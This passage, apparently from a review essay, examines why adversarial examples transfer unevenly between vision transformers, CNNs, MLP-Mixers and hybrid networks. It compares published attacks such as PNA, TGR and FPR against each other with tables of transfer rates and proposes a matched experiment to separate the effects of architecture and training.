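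*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested transfer in both directions. The sources were three small CNNs and ViT-Tiny/16, and the targets were seven large CNNs and ViT-Base/16, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The study attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255 with MIG, an iterative attack with momentum that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph.

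They report the accuracy of each target. The table shows these results as error rates, averaged over the models in each group. The asymmetry is in percentage points and is calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Source to target | Both ordinary | Only source adversarially trained | Only target adversarially trained | Both adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 72.7% | 77.8% | 53.3% | 91.0% |
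| ViT to ViT | 66.1% | 60.6% | 51.7% | 93.1% |
| ViT to CNN | 58.9% | 65.7% | 50.6% | 76.2% |
| CNN to ViT | 47.6% | 65.3% | 45.1% | 80.7% |
| Asymmetry | +11.3 | +0.5 | +5.5 | −4.5 |

Between ordinary models, adversarial examples transfer better from the ViT to CNNs than from CNNs to the ViT. When only the source is adversarially trained, this asymmetry almost disappears, because the training raises the error rate by 17.7 points from CNN to ViT but by only 6.8 from ViT to CNN. When both models are adversarially trained, the order reverses.

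These rates include ordinary errors, which were more common for the CNNs. With ordinary training, the CNN targets got 22.5% of the clean photographs wrong on average and the ViT got 16.2% wrong. If we assume that every ordinary error remains after the attack and apply the same correction as for Benz and colleagues' rates, the asymmetries are +9.5, −2.8, +3.1 and −9.0 points, in the order of the columns. After this correction, the usual direction holds only for ordinary sources.

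Awad and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes models rely on parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, instead of local texture. Different models share these features, so perturbations that disrupt them should transfer well. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels most influenced the predictions for example images. The explanation fits the large gain for CNN sources, but transfer within families still exceeds transfer between them by about 14 points among adversarially trained models, compared with 16 among ordinary models.

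Only one ViT served as a source and only one, much larger, as a target. The two directions therefore involve different pairs of models, and a difference of a few points may reflect these particular ViTs. Awad and colleagues describe their training protocols as identical, but they trained the CNNs with one optimiser and early stopping, and the ViTs with another optimiser for a fixed 300 epochs. Their results show that training can change the size of the asymmetry and perhaps its direction, but they do not isolate the effect of architecture.

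### Pretraining and large patches

A study of adversarial patches suggests that pretraining also matters among ViTs. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a method that hides people from CNN-based detectors using a printable patch with creases like those in clothing. They applied it to four ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned to distinguish pictures of people from other pictures.

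Cools and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on the same 20,000 images, training only the last four of the 12 layers and the classifier. The patch embedding, position codes and first eight layers stayed fixed, so most of each network still came from its original pretraining. The adversarial patches made the model pretrained on ImageNet-21K miss 40.04% of the people. The model pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, missed 99.97%, and the one pretrained with its successor, DINOv3, missed 65.17%. The fourth model, which Cools and colleagues describe as pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, missed 66.40%.

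Cools and colleagues conclude that larger pretraining datasets make ViTs more resistant. The comparison between the first and fourth models only weakly supports this, because Google's published weights for the fourth model were also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The DINOv3 figure may include many ordinary errors, because in the test after fine-tuning, that model missed 31% of people even without a patch.

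These are also probably not transfer rates from CNNs. The introduction describes patches made on a CNN detector, YOLOv5, and applied to the ViTs. But the method section gives a loss based on the ViT classifier's predictions, and the results list a different number of optimisation steps for each ViT. This suggests that Cools and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each model, in which case the figures measure direct attacks.

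Even if the patches did come from a CNN, they would be weak evidence about how small perturbations transfer. Each patch covered 30% to 60% of the image and could change the pixels there by any amount. A patch that large can hide much of a person or add a conspicuous new object, and might cause errors in any model. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can change every pixel but leaves the person plainly visible. Cools and colleagues did not compare their patches with random ones of the same size, which they leave to future work, so the share of errors caused by the adversarial pattern is unknown.

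### Requirements for a matched experiment

A defender of the architectural explanations can reply that an accident in the training of one model cannot explain why the same direction of asymmetry keeps recurring. Mahmood, Benz, Shao and Aldahdooh, each with colleagues, all found it with different attacks and sets of models. Li and colleagues found it with models that were all pretrained on ImageNet, and the ViT and BiT models show it despite their similar pretraining.

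This reply has some merit, but the studies are not fully independent, because many used ready-made models with the same difference in pretraining. If that difference causes the asymmetry, those studies will all reproduce it.

Newer studies do not necessarily fill this gap. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,500 tests on medical images with four CNNs and three transformers, but only of transfer within each family. It also used ImageNet models without fine-tuning them for the medical classes, so ordinary errors may account for much of the reported attack success.

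A better experiment would vary architecture and training separately. Let r(a_p → b_q) be the transfer rate from architecture a trained under conditions p to architecture b trained under conditions q. With V for ViT and C for CNN, the effects of architecture and training on the direction of transfer are

$$D_{\text{arch}}(p) = r(V_p \to C_p) - r(C_p \to V_p)$$

$$D_{\text{train}}(a) = r(a_p \to a_q) - r(a_q \to a_p)$$

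The first quantity compares two architectures under the same conditions, and the second compares one architecture under two sets of conditions. For example, the second quantity is 64.5 − 43.4 = 21.1 points for the two versions of ViT-L-16, where p is 224-pixel inputs and q is 512-pixel inputs.

To measure the first, researchers would need a CNN and a ViT with similar accuracy and numbers of parameters, trained on the same images at the same size, with the same augmentation and number of epochs. They would train each model several times from different random starting weights, because a single pair could differ by chance. The transfer tests would then use the same attack and budget in both directions, on images that all the models classify correctly, with random noise of equal size as a control.

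Choosing one training recipe for both architectures is difficult. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with a CNN recipe, its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%. When they adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the transformer's optimiser, training collapsed. A recipe that puts one architecture at a disadvantage would create a new imbalance, so the experiment should train both architectures with each of at least two workable recipes.

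A first test would need no new training, because Bai and colleagues released a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S that closely match in size, training data, number of epochs and accuracy. Measuring transfer between them in both directions would show whether the usual asymmetry persists under those conditions. Testing the effect of the remaining differences in optimiser and augmentation would require the full experiment. If the asymmetry stayed near 20 points under every shared recipe, training conditions could not explain its usual direction. If it disappeared or changed sign between recipes, training conditions would explain it better than architecture alone.

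## The view that vision transformers were attacked with the wrong methods

Researchers developed FGSM, PGD and MIM before the ViT existed and tested them on CNNs. If these attacks are poorly suited to ViTs, low transfer from ViTs may be due more to the attacks than to the models. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) make the strongest version of this argument in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, writing that the low rates are "only due to the sub-optimal attack procedures". They mean that the rates are low for such large and accurate models, not compared with transfer from CNNs to ViTs.

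### Larger source models

Naseer and colleagues began with DeiT-T (5 million parameters), DeiT-S (22 million) and DeiT-B (86 million). They ran 10 steps of MIM at a budget of 16/255 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often each target's prediction changed. Transfer to ViT-L fell from 63.8% with DeiT-T to 57.5% with DeiT-B, and transfer to ResNet-152 fell from 45.6% to 44.7%. They had expected DeiT-B to be the best source because the largest model has the richest features.

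The fall for ResNet-152 is too small to mean much, since each rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With PGD, the rate instead rises from 24.0% to 25.6%. The same study has better evidence of a decline. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, MIM's transfer to ResNet-152 fell from 48.2% with DeiT-T to 41.6% with DeiT-B. With DIM, which adds random resizing and padding to MIM, it fell from 68.3% to 59.1% on the smaller set. The decline therefore depends on the attack and the images, but a 17-fold increase in parameters clearly brought little benefit.

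### A classifier after every block

A DeiT model has 12 blocks in sequence. Each passes on the patch tokens and the class token, the extra token from which the final layer computes the class scores. An ordinary attack raises the loss only at the end of this sequence. But the class token has the same length after every block, so the final classifier can also be applied earlier. If f₁ to f₁₂ are the blocks and g is the final classifier, this gives 12 classifiers:

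$$F_k = g \circ f_k \circ \cdots \circ f_1, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 12$$

Naseer and colleagues call this a self-ensemble. The attack raises the sum of their losses:

$$\max_{x^*} \sum_{k=1}^{12} J(F_k(x^*), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The self-ensemble requires a perturbation to mislead the model at several depths, so it is harder for the perturbation to succeed by exploiting a peculiarity of the last few blocks. The method adds no parameters and takes almost no extra time.

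This attack's weakness is that the final classifier is trained only on the last class token. On ordinary images, the classifiers after the first six blocks have almost zero accuracy, so they give the attack little useful information. Token refinement is meant to correct this by adding a small module after each block. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, processes them with a convolutional block and averages the result into one vector. It also passes the class token through a linear layer, adds the two vectors and sends the sum to the classifier. Naseer and colleagues froze the original model and trained only these modules, for one pass through the ImageNet training set. This raised the average accuracy of the 12 classifiers by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model.

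The table gives transfer rates to two CNNs, using MIM throughout.

| Source and target | Ordinary attack | Self-ensemble | Self-ensemble and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T to ResNet-152 | 45.6% | 45.6% | 54.0% |
| DeiT-S to ResNet-152 | 45.1% | 49.5% | 61.7% |
| DeiT-B to ResNet-152 | 44.7% | 54.3% | 70.2% |
| DeiT-T to DenseNet-201 | 53.3% | 54.5% | 63.0% |
| DeiT-S to DenseNet-201 | 52.7% | 58.4% | 71.7% |
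| DeiT-B to DenseNet-201 | 52.1% | 63.3% | 79.1% |

With the new attack, the largest model becomes the best source. The middle column is the clearest evidence for the claim because it uses the same trained weights as the first column. For DeiT-B, the self-ensemble alone adds about 10 points, so the ordinary attack had not used the model's full potential as a source.

The gain from refinement is harder to interpret because the modules contain convolutions. The attack's gradients pass through them, so the source is no longer a pure transformer. For DeiT-B, the self-ensemble alone raised transfer to the four CNN targets by an average of 9.9 points and to the five transformer targets by 11.3 points. Refinement then added 15.9 points for the CNNs but only 8.7 for the transformers. This is partly because some transformer rates were already close to 100%, but refinement may also have made the source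 more like a CNN.

The self-ensemble did less well in an independent test. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, by Zhipeng Wei and colleagues, applied it without refinement to four different transformers and measured transfer to four CNNs. The average success rate was 15.0%, compared with 14.2% for plain I-FGSM. Wei and colleagues attribute the small gain to source models such as PiT-B and Visformer-S, which have few class tokens or none. The method's success on DeiT therefore does not carry over to every transformer.

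### Ignoring the attention gradients

Zhipeng Wei and colleagues changed the gradient instead of the loss. In one self-attention head, let Z hold the input tokens, A the attention weights and W^V the learned matrix that turns tokens into values. The output is Z′ = AZW^V, and its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial Z'}{\partial Z} = (I \otimes A)\,\frac{\partial (ZW^V)}{\partial Z} + \big((ZW^V)^\top \otimes I\big)\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial Z}$$

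Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which arranges the derivatives of matrices into one large matrix. The first part describes how a change in the tokens alters the values being averaged, and the second describes how it alters the weights of that average. The Pay No Attention (PNA) attack drops the second part by setting ∂A/∂Z to zero. The model still computes its attention weights when it classifies the image, but the attack treats them as constants when it backpropagates to the pixels.

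Leaving out the attention gradients discards correct information about the source model, but it can help the perturbation fool other models. Zhipeng Wei and colleagues argue that attention weights are highly specific to each model, so a perturbation that exploits them transfers poorly. They also cite earlier work on CNNs which found that perturbations transfer worse when their effect depends on interactions between different parts of the image. Without the attention gradients, the attack can treat each patch more independently.

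To test this, they divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping or skipping the attention gradients in each group. They used 2,000 images and 10 steps of I-FGSM at a budget of 16/255. The success rate was lowest (29.92%) when they kept all the attention gradients and highest (42.47%) when they skipped them all.

These rates are for transfer to other transformers, not to CNNs. The 42.47% appears again in their breakdown of the attack's components, as the average for transformer targets, but the rate before the change is 26.97% there, not 29.92%, and they do not explain the discrepancy. For the four CNNs (three Inception models and a ResNet), skipping the attention gradients raised the rate from 10.63% to 18.75%. This is a large relative improvement, but more than four in five adversarial examples still failed.

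### Random patches and larger perturbations

Their second attack, PatchOut, changes only some patches at each step. If the mask M is 1 inside a random selection of patches and 0 elsewhere, the attack maximises

$$J(x + M \odot \delta,\, y) + \lambda \|\delta\|_2$$

where δ is the perturbation and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Zhipeng Wei and colleagues select 130 of the 196 patches at each step, so each patch takes part in about two-thirds of them. Because the selection keeps changing, the perturbation can't rely on one exact arrangement of altered patches. The term λ‖δ‖₂ is a separate addition that rewards a larger overall perturbation, though no pixel value may exceed the budget.

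The breakdown for ViT-B/16 shows how much each component contributes.

| Added to plain I-FGSM | Transformer targets | CNN targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% |
| Reward for a larger perturbation | 37.8% | 16.6% |
| PNA | 42.5% | 18.8% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% |

Against CNNs, PatchOut alone adds only 2 points, while the reward for a larger perturbation adds 6. The reward makes the attack use more of its perturbation budget and could be added to an attack on any model, not just transformers.

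Momentum is just as general and has an even larger effect. In a separate comparison with ViT-B/16 as the source, MIM alone reached 35.6% on the CNNs, almost as much as the three new components together achieved without momentum. Adding the components to MIM raised the rate by about 13 points, to 48.8%. The low starting rate of 10.6% was therefore mainly a result of using plain I-FGSM. Mahmood and colleagues had already included MIM in their transfer tests, so their rates should be compared with the MIM baseline.

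### Removing extreme gradients

PNA removes all gradients through the attention weights. Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), introduced by Zhang, Huang and colleagues in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023), removes only the most extreme ones, but also does so in other parts of the network. They argue that tokens with very large or very small gradients reflect peculiarities of the source model. As the attack works backwards through each block, TGR finds the tokens with the highest and lowest gradient in each channel and sets those entries to zero. In an attention map, where each entry corresponds to a pair of tokens, it sets the whole row and column to zero. It also scales down the remaining gradients, to a quarter of their size in the attention maps and fully connected layers and to three-quarters where the model computes queries,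 keys and values.

With ViT-B/16 as the source, TGR raised average transfer to four CNNs from MIM's 29.0% to 42.7%. Applying TGR only to the attention maps gave 38.1%, compared with 33.7% for the queries, keys and values and 30.0% for the fully connected layers. This agrees with PNA's finding that the gradients passing through the attention maps hinder transfer most.

The explanation based on extreme values is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues also tested variance tuning, a general method that adjusts each gradient using gradients at nearby points. It left the variance of the gradients inside ViT-B/16 more than four times as high as TGR did (19.1 compared with 4.4), yet its adversarial examples transferred to the CNNs almost as well, at 41.3%. With PiT-B, a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens in stages, TGR had a much larger advantage, at 68.0% compared with 44.2%. The benefit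 of an attack designed for transformers therefore varies widely between transformers.

### Later attacks on a common benchmark

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even with the same source, budget and number of steps. MIM attacks from ViT-B/16 to CNNs succeed 29.0% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 50.2% of the time in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The two papers used different target CNNs and chose their images differently. Zhang and colleagues checked that the models classified almost all of their images correctly before the attack, while Ren and colleagues chose images at random, so ordinary classification errors may raise the rates Ren and colleagues report.

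Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many attacks on the same 1,000 images, with the same targets, 10 steps and a budget of 16/255. The table lists five attacks designed for transformers. The first uses its own fine-tuned model as the source, and the other four use the same ViT. The last column is the average for PiT, Visformer and Swin.

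| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | CNN average | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ensemble and refinement (2021) | 48.9% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% | 53.1% |
| PNA and PatchOut (2022) | 47.3% | 69.3% | 62.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| TGR (2023) | 57.9% | 80.3% | 76.1% | 61.4% | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| FPR (2025) | 56.6% | 83.6% | 81.4% | 70.9% | 73.1% | 64.2% |
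| LL2S (2025) | 76.8% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 79.1% | 84.3% | 85.8% |

The attacks of 2025 change how the source model processes the image, not only how the attack computes gradients. Ren and colleagues' method, forward propagation refinement (FPR), multiplies the attention weights A in some blocks by random numbers M and applies the softmax again:

$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M), \qquad M_{ij} \sim U(1-d,\ 1+d)$$

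For ViT-B they set d to 25, so the random numbers range from −24 to 26. They explain that extreme products push the new weights towards 0 or 1, where the softmax passes back almost no gradient. This can happen when attention is concentrated on a few tokens. When attention is spread evenly over 197 tokens, each weight is about 0.005, and multiplying it by 26 gives only 0.13. The second softmax then makes the weights nearly equal, which erases most of the original attention pattern. In both cases the attack depends less on the source's own attention, as with PNA. FPR also mixes each block's output with its outputs from earlier attack steps, which smooths out sudden changes.

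LL2S, from *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025), randomly drops some attention weights and mixes in tokens from the unaltered image, among other changes. As it drops more weights, transfer rises and then falls, peaking at a different point for each target. Dropping too many also weakens the attack on the source itself. Some loss of precision on the source can therefore improve transfer, but changing the source too much removes information the attack needs.

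The benchmark doesn't include results for plain MIM from the ViT, so it can't be used to measure the total improvement. Ren and colleagues' comparison partly fills this gap. From ViT-B to six CNNs, the average attack success rate was 50.2% with MIM, 65.5% with PNA and PatchOut, 76.2% with TGR and 83.8% with FPR. Both studies suggest that ViTs can be strong sources of adversarial examples against CNNs.

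The benchmark also supports this view by showing that adversarial examples made on a ViT can fool CNNs more often than those made on another CNN, when the attack suits the ViT. Against VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, PNA and PatchOut on the ViT succeeded 62.0% of the time on average, compared with 49.6% for MIM on ResNet-50. This doesn't make the ViT a better source in general, because attacks fitted to ResNet-50 raise that model's success rates too.

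### A stronger source and a wider asymmetry

These attacks strengthen transfer from transformers, which was usually already the stronger direction. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MIM on ResNet-50 fools the ViT 14.5% of the time. Attacks on the ViT fool ResNet-50 47.3% of the time with PNA and PatchOut and 76.8% with LL2S. The difference between the directions grows from 33 to 62 points because only the attack generated on the ViT improved, while both models stayed the same.

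An attack designed for ViT sources changes only the rates from ViTs to other ViTs and from ViTs to CNNs. Each percentage point it adds to the ViT-to-CNN rate widens the asymmetry by one point. It narrows the family gap only if it raises the ViT-to-CNN rate more than the ViT-to-ViT rate, and then by only half the difference, because rates from CNN sources make up the other half of each average. The next table applies this to four of the attacks, with increases in percentage points averaged over each study's targets. The baseline is plain I-FGSM for PNA and MIM for the others.

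| Attack and source | Increase to other transformers | Increase to CNNs | Effect on family gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ensemble and refinement, DeiT-B | 20.0 | 25.8 | −2.9 |
| PNA, ViT-B/16 | 15.5 | 8.1 | +3.7 |
| TGR, ViT-B/16 | 19.9 | 13.7 | +3.1 |
| FPR, ViT-B | 33.1 | 33.6 | −0.3 |

The better attacks changed the family gap by less than 4 points in either direction, but they would increase the asymmetry by 8 to 34 points if transfer from CNNs stayed the same. They mostly made adversarial examples from ViTs transfer better to every kind of target, rather than removing a particular obstacle between ViTs and CNNs.

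These figures might understate the effect on the gap in other studies. In Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet tests, adversarial examples made on one ViT already fooled another 90% of the time, so a better attack could add at most 10 points there but much more against the CNNs. If a perfect attack made examples from ViTs fool both families 100% of the time, the family gap would fall from 57 points to 33, because examples made on a ResNet would still fool the other ResNet 88.1% of the time and the ViTs only 22.7%. The asymmetry would rise from 19.5 points to 77.3. Better attacks on ViT sources could explain at most about two-fifths of that family gap and none of the asymmetry.

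The claim of Naseer and colleagues could help explain the asymmetry only if ordinary attacks exploited CNN sources even less fully than ViT sources. There are signs that these attacks do not fully exploit CNNs either. Naseer and colleagues adapted token refinement to ResNet-50, which improved transfer, though by less than for DeiT-S, and Zhang and colleagues improved transfer from a ResNet with a version of TGR. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) still found the asymmetry when it applied a range of general gradient attacks in both directions. With every attack, Inception-v3's adversarial examples fooled ViT-B/16 much less often than ViT-B/16's fooled Inception-v3.

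### Whether better transfer means similar features

If Zhipeng Wei and colleagues are right that convolutional networks and vision transformers differ less than they might seem to, the explanation based on different image features is weaker.

The PNA results partly test whether attention gradients mainly exploit something that transformers share with one another but not with CNNs. If they did, removing them, as PNA does, should make the attack more effective against CNNs but little better, or even worse, against other transformers. It helped against both. PNA roughly doubled the odds of success (successes divided by failures, which takes account of the different starting rates), from 0.37 to 0.74 for transformer targets and from 0.12 to 0.23 for CNN targets. The attention gradients therefore seem to carry details of the individual source model more than details of its family. Removing them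 makes the perturbation transfer better to both kinds of target but leaves the ratio between their odds almost unchanged.

Better transfer counts against an extreme version of the different-features view, in which CNNs use almost nothing that a ViT's perturbation can disrupt. LL2S fools ResNet-50 76.8% of the time without using any CNN. But one perturbation may disrupt several features at once, so it could fool both models even if they shared no features. For example, it could change a cat's outline enough to fool the ViT and its fur enough to fool the ResNet.

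The wrong classes the models predict would be more informative than the attack success rates. If a perturbation made on a ViT disrupts features that a CNN shares, the two models should choose the same wrong class more often than they do on images with equally strong random noise. If their mistakes are unrelated, high transfer would show only that both models are vulnerable to the same perturbation.

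## What MLP-Mixer and hybrid networks show

The proposed explanations make different predictions about MLP-Mixer, hybrid networks and ConvNeXt, which combine properties that usually occur apart. Mixer splits the image into patches but doesn't use attention, while hybrids use both convolution and attention. ConvNeXt is a CNN with design choices borrowed from transformers, including a first layer that cuts the image into patches.

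If a mismatch with the patch grid blocks transfer, adversarial examples should transfer well between Mixer and a ViT, which both divide the image into 16×16-pixel patches, and poorly between Mixer and a ResNet. The same pattern should appear if transfer depends on how early a network relates distant parts of the image, because Mixer, like a ViT, does this from its first layer. If attention itself protects a ViT, Mixer, which has no attention, should be about as easy to fool as a CNN. A hybrid that starts with convolutional layers has no patch grid at the pixel level, so if the grid mismatch blocks transfer, a CNN's adversarial examples should fool the hybrid easily.

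When Benz and colleagues filtered ordinary photographs by frequency, Mixer's accuracy fell in a pattern more like that of the CNNs than that of the ViTs. If adversarial examples transfer better between models that use similar image features, they should transfer more readily between Mixer and ResNets than between Mixer and ViTs. The models' training leads to the same prediction, since these Mixers and the standard ResNets were trained only on ImageNet, while the ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

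If ordinary attacks crafted on ViTs are weak because of the gradients through attention, Mixer should be a better source than a ViT, because it has no attention.

### Mixer between the two families

The transfer table of Benz and colleagues includes two Mixers. Mixer-B/16 misclassifies 13.8% of the unaltered images and Mixer-L/16 misclassifies 20.0%, so the table below again subtracts each target's error rate on unaltered images.

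| Source and target | Reported rate | Ordinary errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to Mixer-B/16 | 48.8% | 13.8% | 35.0 points |
| Mixer-B/16 to ViT-B/16 | 33.9% | 9.3% | 24.6 points |
| Mixer-B/16 to ResNet-50 | 32.0% | 7.0% | 25.0 points |
| ResNet-50 to Mixer-B/16 | 28.4% | 13.8% | 14.6 points |

The same correction, averaged over the two models of each kind, gives these figures in percentage points:

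| Source | ViT target | Mixer target | ResNet target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 77.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| Mixer | 16.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| ResNet | 6.1 | 15.0 | 69.5 |

The results give little support to the grid argument. Averaged over both directions, transfer is 24 points between ViTs and Mixers, 19 between Mixers and ResNets, and about 70 within each family. Adversarial examples made on the Mixers fool the ResNets more often than the ViTs, so the grid that Mixers and ViTs share doesn't help these examples transfer.

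Against ResNets, the Mixers are almost as strong a source as the ViTs (23.2 and 24.4 points). A network therefore doesn't need attention to produce adversarial examples that fool CNNs. Mixer also isn't a better source than a ViT, although the simplest version of the attack explanation predicts that it should be, because it has no attention gradients.

Mixers and ViTs differ more as targets than as sources. Adversarial examples from the ResNets raise the error rate by 15.0 points on the Mixers but only 6.1 on the ViTs. This difference accounts for most of the drop in asymmetry, from about 18 points between ViTs and ResNets to about 8 between Mixers and ResNets. The ViTs may be harder to fool because of attention or because of their larger pretraining dataset. Benz and colleagues directly attacked ViTs trained on ImageNet alone but left them out of the transfer table, where they would have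 helped to separate the two causes.

Mixer may also be more sensitive than ViT to image disturbances in general. Across 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, Mixer-B/16 classified 47.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 58.9% for ViT-B/16. Some of the extra errors on Mixer may therefore be unrelated to the structure of the ResNets' perturbations.

Two other ResNets in the table had extra pretraining on a very large collection of images with hashtags. Replacing ResNet-50 with its pretrained version reduces the corrected asymmetry with ViT-B/16 from 16.3 to 10.8 points, and with Mixer-B/16 from 10.4 to 7.0. In both cases, the asymmetry is about a third smaller but has the same direction.

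In another of their measurements, Mixer resembled the ViTs. They attacked every model directly with a very small perturbation budget and compared accuracy class by class. The ViTs and Mixers had relatively similar accuracy profiles across classes, and the two ResNets resembled each other. However, under attack the ResNets classified few images correctly in most classes, which alone would make their profiles look different from those of the more robust models.

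### One perturbation for every image

Universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image, gave a very different result. At a budget of 10/255, patterns made on any of the ViTs or ResNets fooled both Mixers more than 95% of the time. The pattern from ResNet-50 fooled Mixer-B/16 on 95.4% of images and ViT-B/16 on 12.2%. The Mixers' patterns fooled the two standard ResNets 35% of the time on average and the ViTs 15%. Transfer was therefore about 61 percentage points higher from ResNets to Mixers than from Mixers to ResNets, whereas it is usually higher from the patch-based network to the CNN.

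Benz and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. One possibility is that Mixer's mixing weights are the same for every image, so a fixed pattern may disturb the network in much the same way each time, whereas a ViT's attention weights change with the image. But this would not explain why it hardly matters which model the pattern comes from. Patterns from every other model have success rates between 95.3% and 96.7% on the Mixers.

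It is also odd that one pattern repeated across images, at a smaller budget, fools the Mixers so much more often than perturbations computed for each image. Per-image perturbations computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 fool Mixer-B/16 only 28.4% of the time. Perhaps almost any repeated pattern defeats these Mixers, or perhaps the test gave them wrongly scaled images. Running a random pattern and a blank one through the same code would help distinguish these explanations. If the result is genuine, dividing images into patches does not by itself protect a network against perturbations computed on a CNN.

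### An attack that masks Mixer's inputs

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer*, asked whether ordinary attacks make poor use of Mixer as a source. Their method randomly deletes part of the input to each Mixer layer while the attack computes its gradients. If I is the input to layer i, the layer receives

$$I_i' = I_i \odot M_i$$

The method randomizes the mask M with probability 0.7. When it does, each entry is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The rest of the time, every entry is 1 and the layer works as usual. On average, the method deletes 14% of the entries. Because the deleted entries keep changing, the perturbation can't depend on one exact combination of tokens and channels.

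They used a budget of 16/255, 50 steps and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly, so ordinary errors do not affect the rates. These are the results for Mixer-B/16 with MIM:

| Target | Type | MIM | MIM with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CNN | 21.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 8.7% | 22.0% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 12.3% | 38.7% |
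| ResMLP-36 | MLP | 21.5% | 52.2% |
| SwinMLP-B | MLP with local windows | 9.1% | 20.7% |

Masking at least doubled almost every transfer rate for all three types of target. Mixer has no attention, so ordinary attacks can fail to make full use of a source model for reasons unrelated to attention. But the gain depends on the source. With the larger Mixer-L/16, masking raised transfer to ResNet-50 from 7.0% to 12.4%, but transfer to ViT-B/16 only from 4.9% to 6.2%.

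Adversarial examples made on Mixer-B/16 fool ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 about equally often, as Benz and colleagues also found. Masking does not change that balance. SwinMLP-B is also built from MLPs, yet Mixer's adversarial examples fool it no more often than they fool ResNet-50, so belonging to the same broad family does not ensure transfer.

Lyu and colleagues also tried the self-ensemble and token refinement methods designed for ViTs. Used alone, these had little effect on Mixer, but combined with masking they made Mixer-B/16 a better source than the CNN DenseNet-201 against VGG-16, MobileNet-V2 and an adversarially trained EfficientNet. The comparison favours Mixer somewhat, because Lyu and colleagues chose the masking probabilities that worked best on the target models, and DenseNet-201 had no equivalent tuning.

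### A hybrid that fools both families

Mahmood and colleagues included a hybrid of ResNet-50 and a ViT in their CIFAR tests. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on the hybrid fooled ViT-B-16 58.1% of the time and the CNN BiT-50x1 61.0% of the time. Examples made on ViT-B-16 fooled the hybrid 22.6% of the time, and those made on BiT-50x1 fooled it 4.7% of the time. The next table gives averages over the three ViTs, two BiT models and two ResNets.

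| Other models | CIFAR-10, from hybrid | CIFAR-10, to hybrid | CIFAR-100, from hybrid | CIFAR-100, to hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTs | 49.7% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 46.3% |
| BiT models | 59.5% | 6.0% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNets | 27.9% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 23.5% |

How to interpret this depends on the order of the layers. Mahmood and colleagues write that the self-attention layers come first, with a ResNet on top. Shao and colleagues describe the opposite order, with the CNN before the transformer, for the hybrid that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. This is the standard design. Mahmood and colleagues take their ViTs from the same paper and label the model "R50-ViT" in their table, so their hybrid very probably starts with the CNN.

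If the convolutional layers come first, the result is hard to reconcile with the grid argument. The pixels pass through overlapping convolutional filters before they reach any attention layer, yet a CNN's adversarial examples still rarely fool the hybrid. On CIFAR-10, BiT examples fool the hybrid 6.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the ordinary ViTs. ResNet examples fool the hybrid slightly more often than the ViTs, at 9.7% and 6.8%. If the attention layers did come first, the hybrid would have a patch grid at the pixels, and these figures would not count against the argument.

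The hybrid is not halfway between a ViT and a CNN as a source either. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on the hybrid fool both kinds of CNN more often than those made on the ViTs, with rates of 59.5% against 49.7% for the BiT models and 27.9% against 15.7% for the ResNets. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that transfer fell as the source became more like a CNN. A perturbation made on this hybrid has to mislead convolutional and attention layers together, which may be why it transfers to both CNNs and ViTs.

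A more recent paper, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025), supports this idea. It reports that adversarial examples transfer better across architectures after the source model is aligned with a second model. It recommends pairing a ViT-like source with a CNN-like partner, and attributes the benefit to structural features from the CNN. Because the improvement comes from changing the source model, this result doesn't explain why a plain CNN's examples fail against ViTs.

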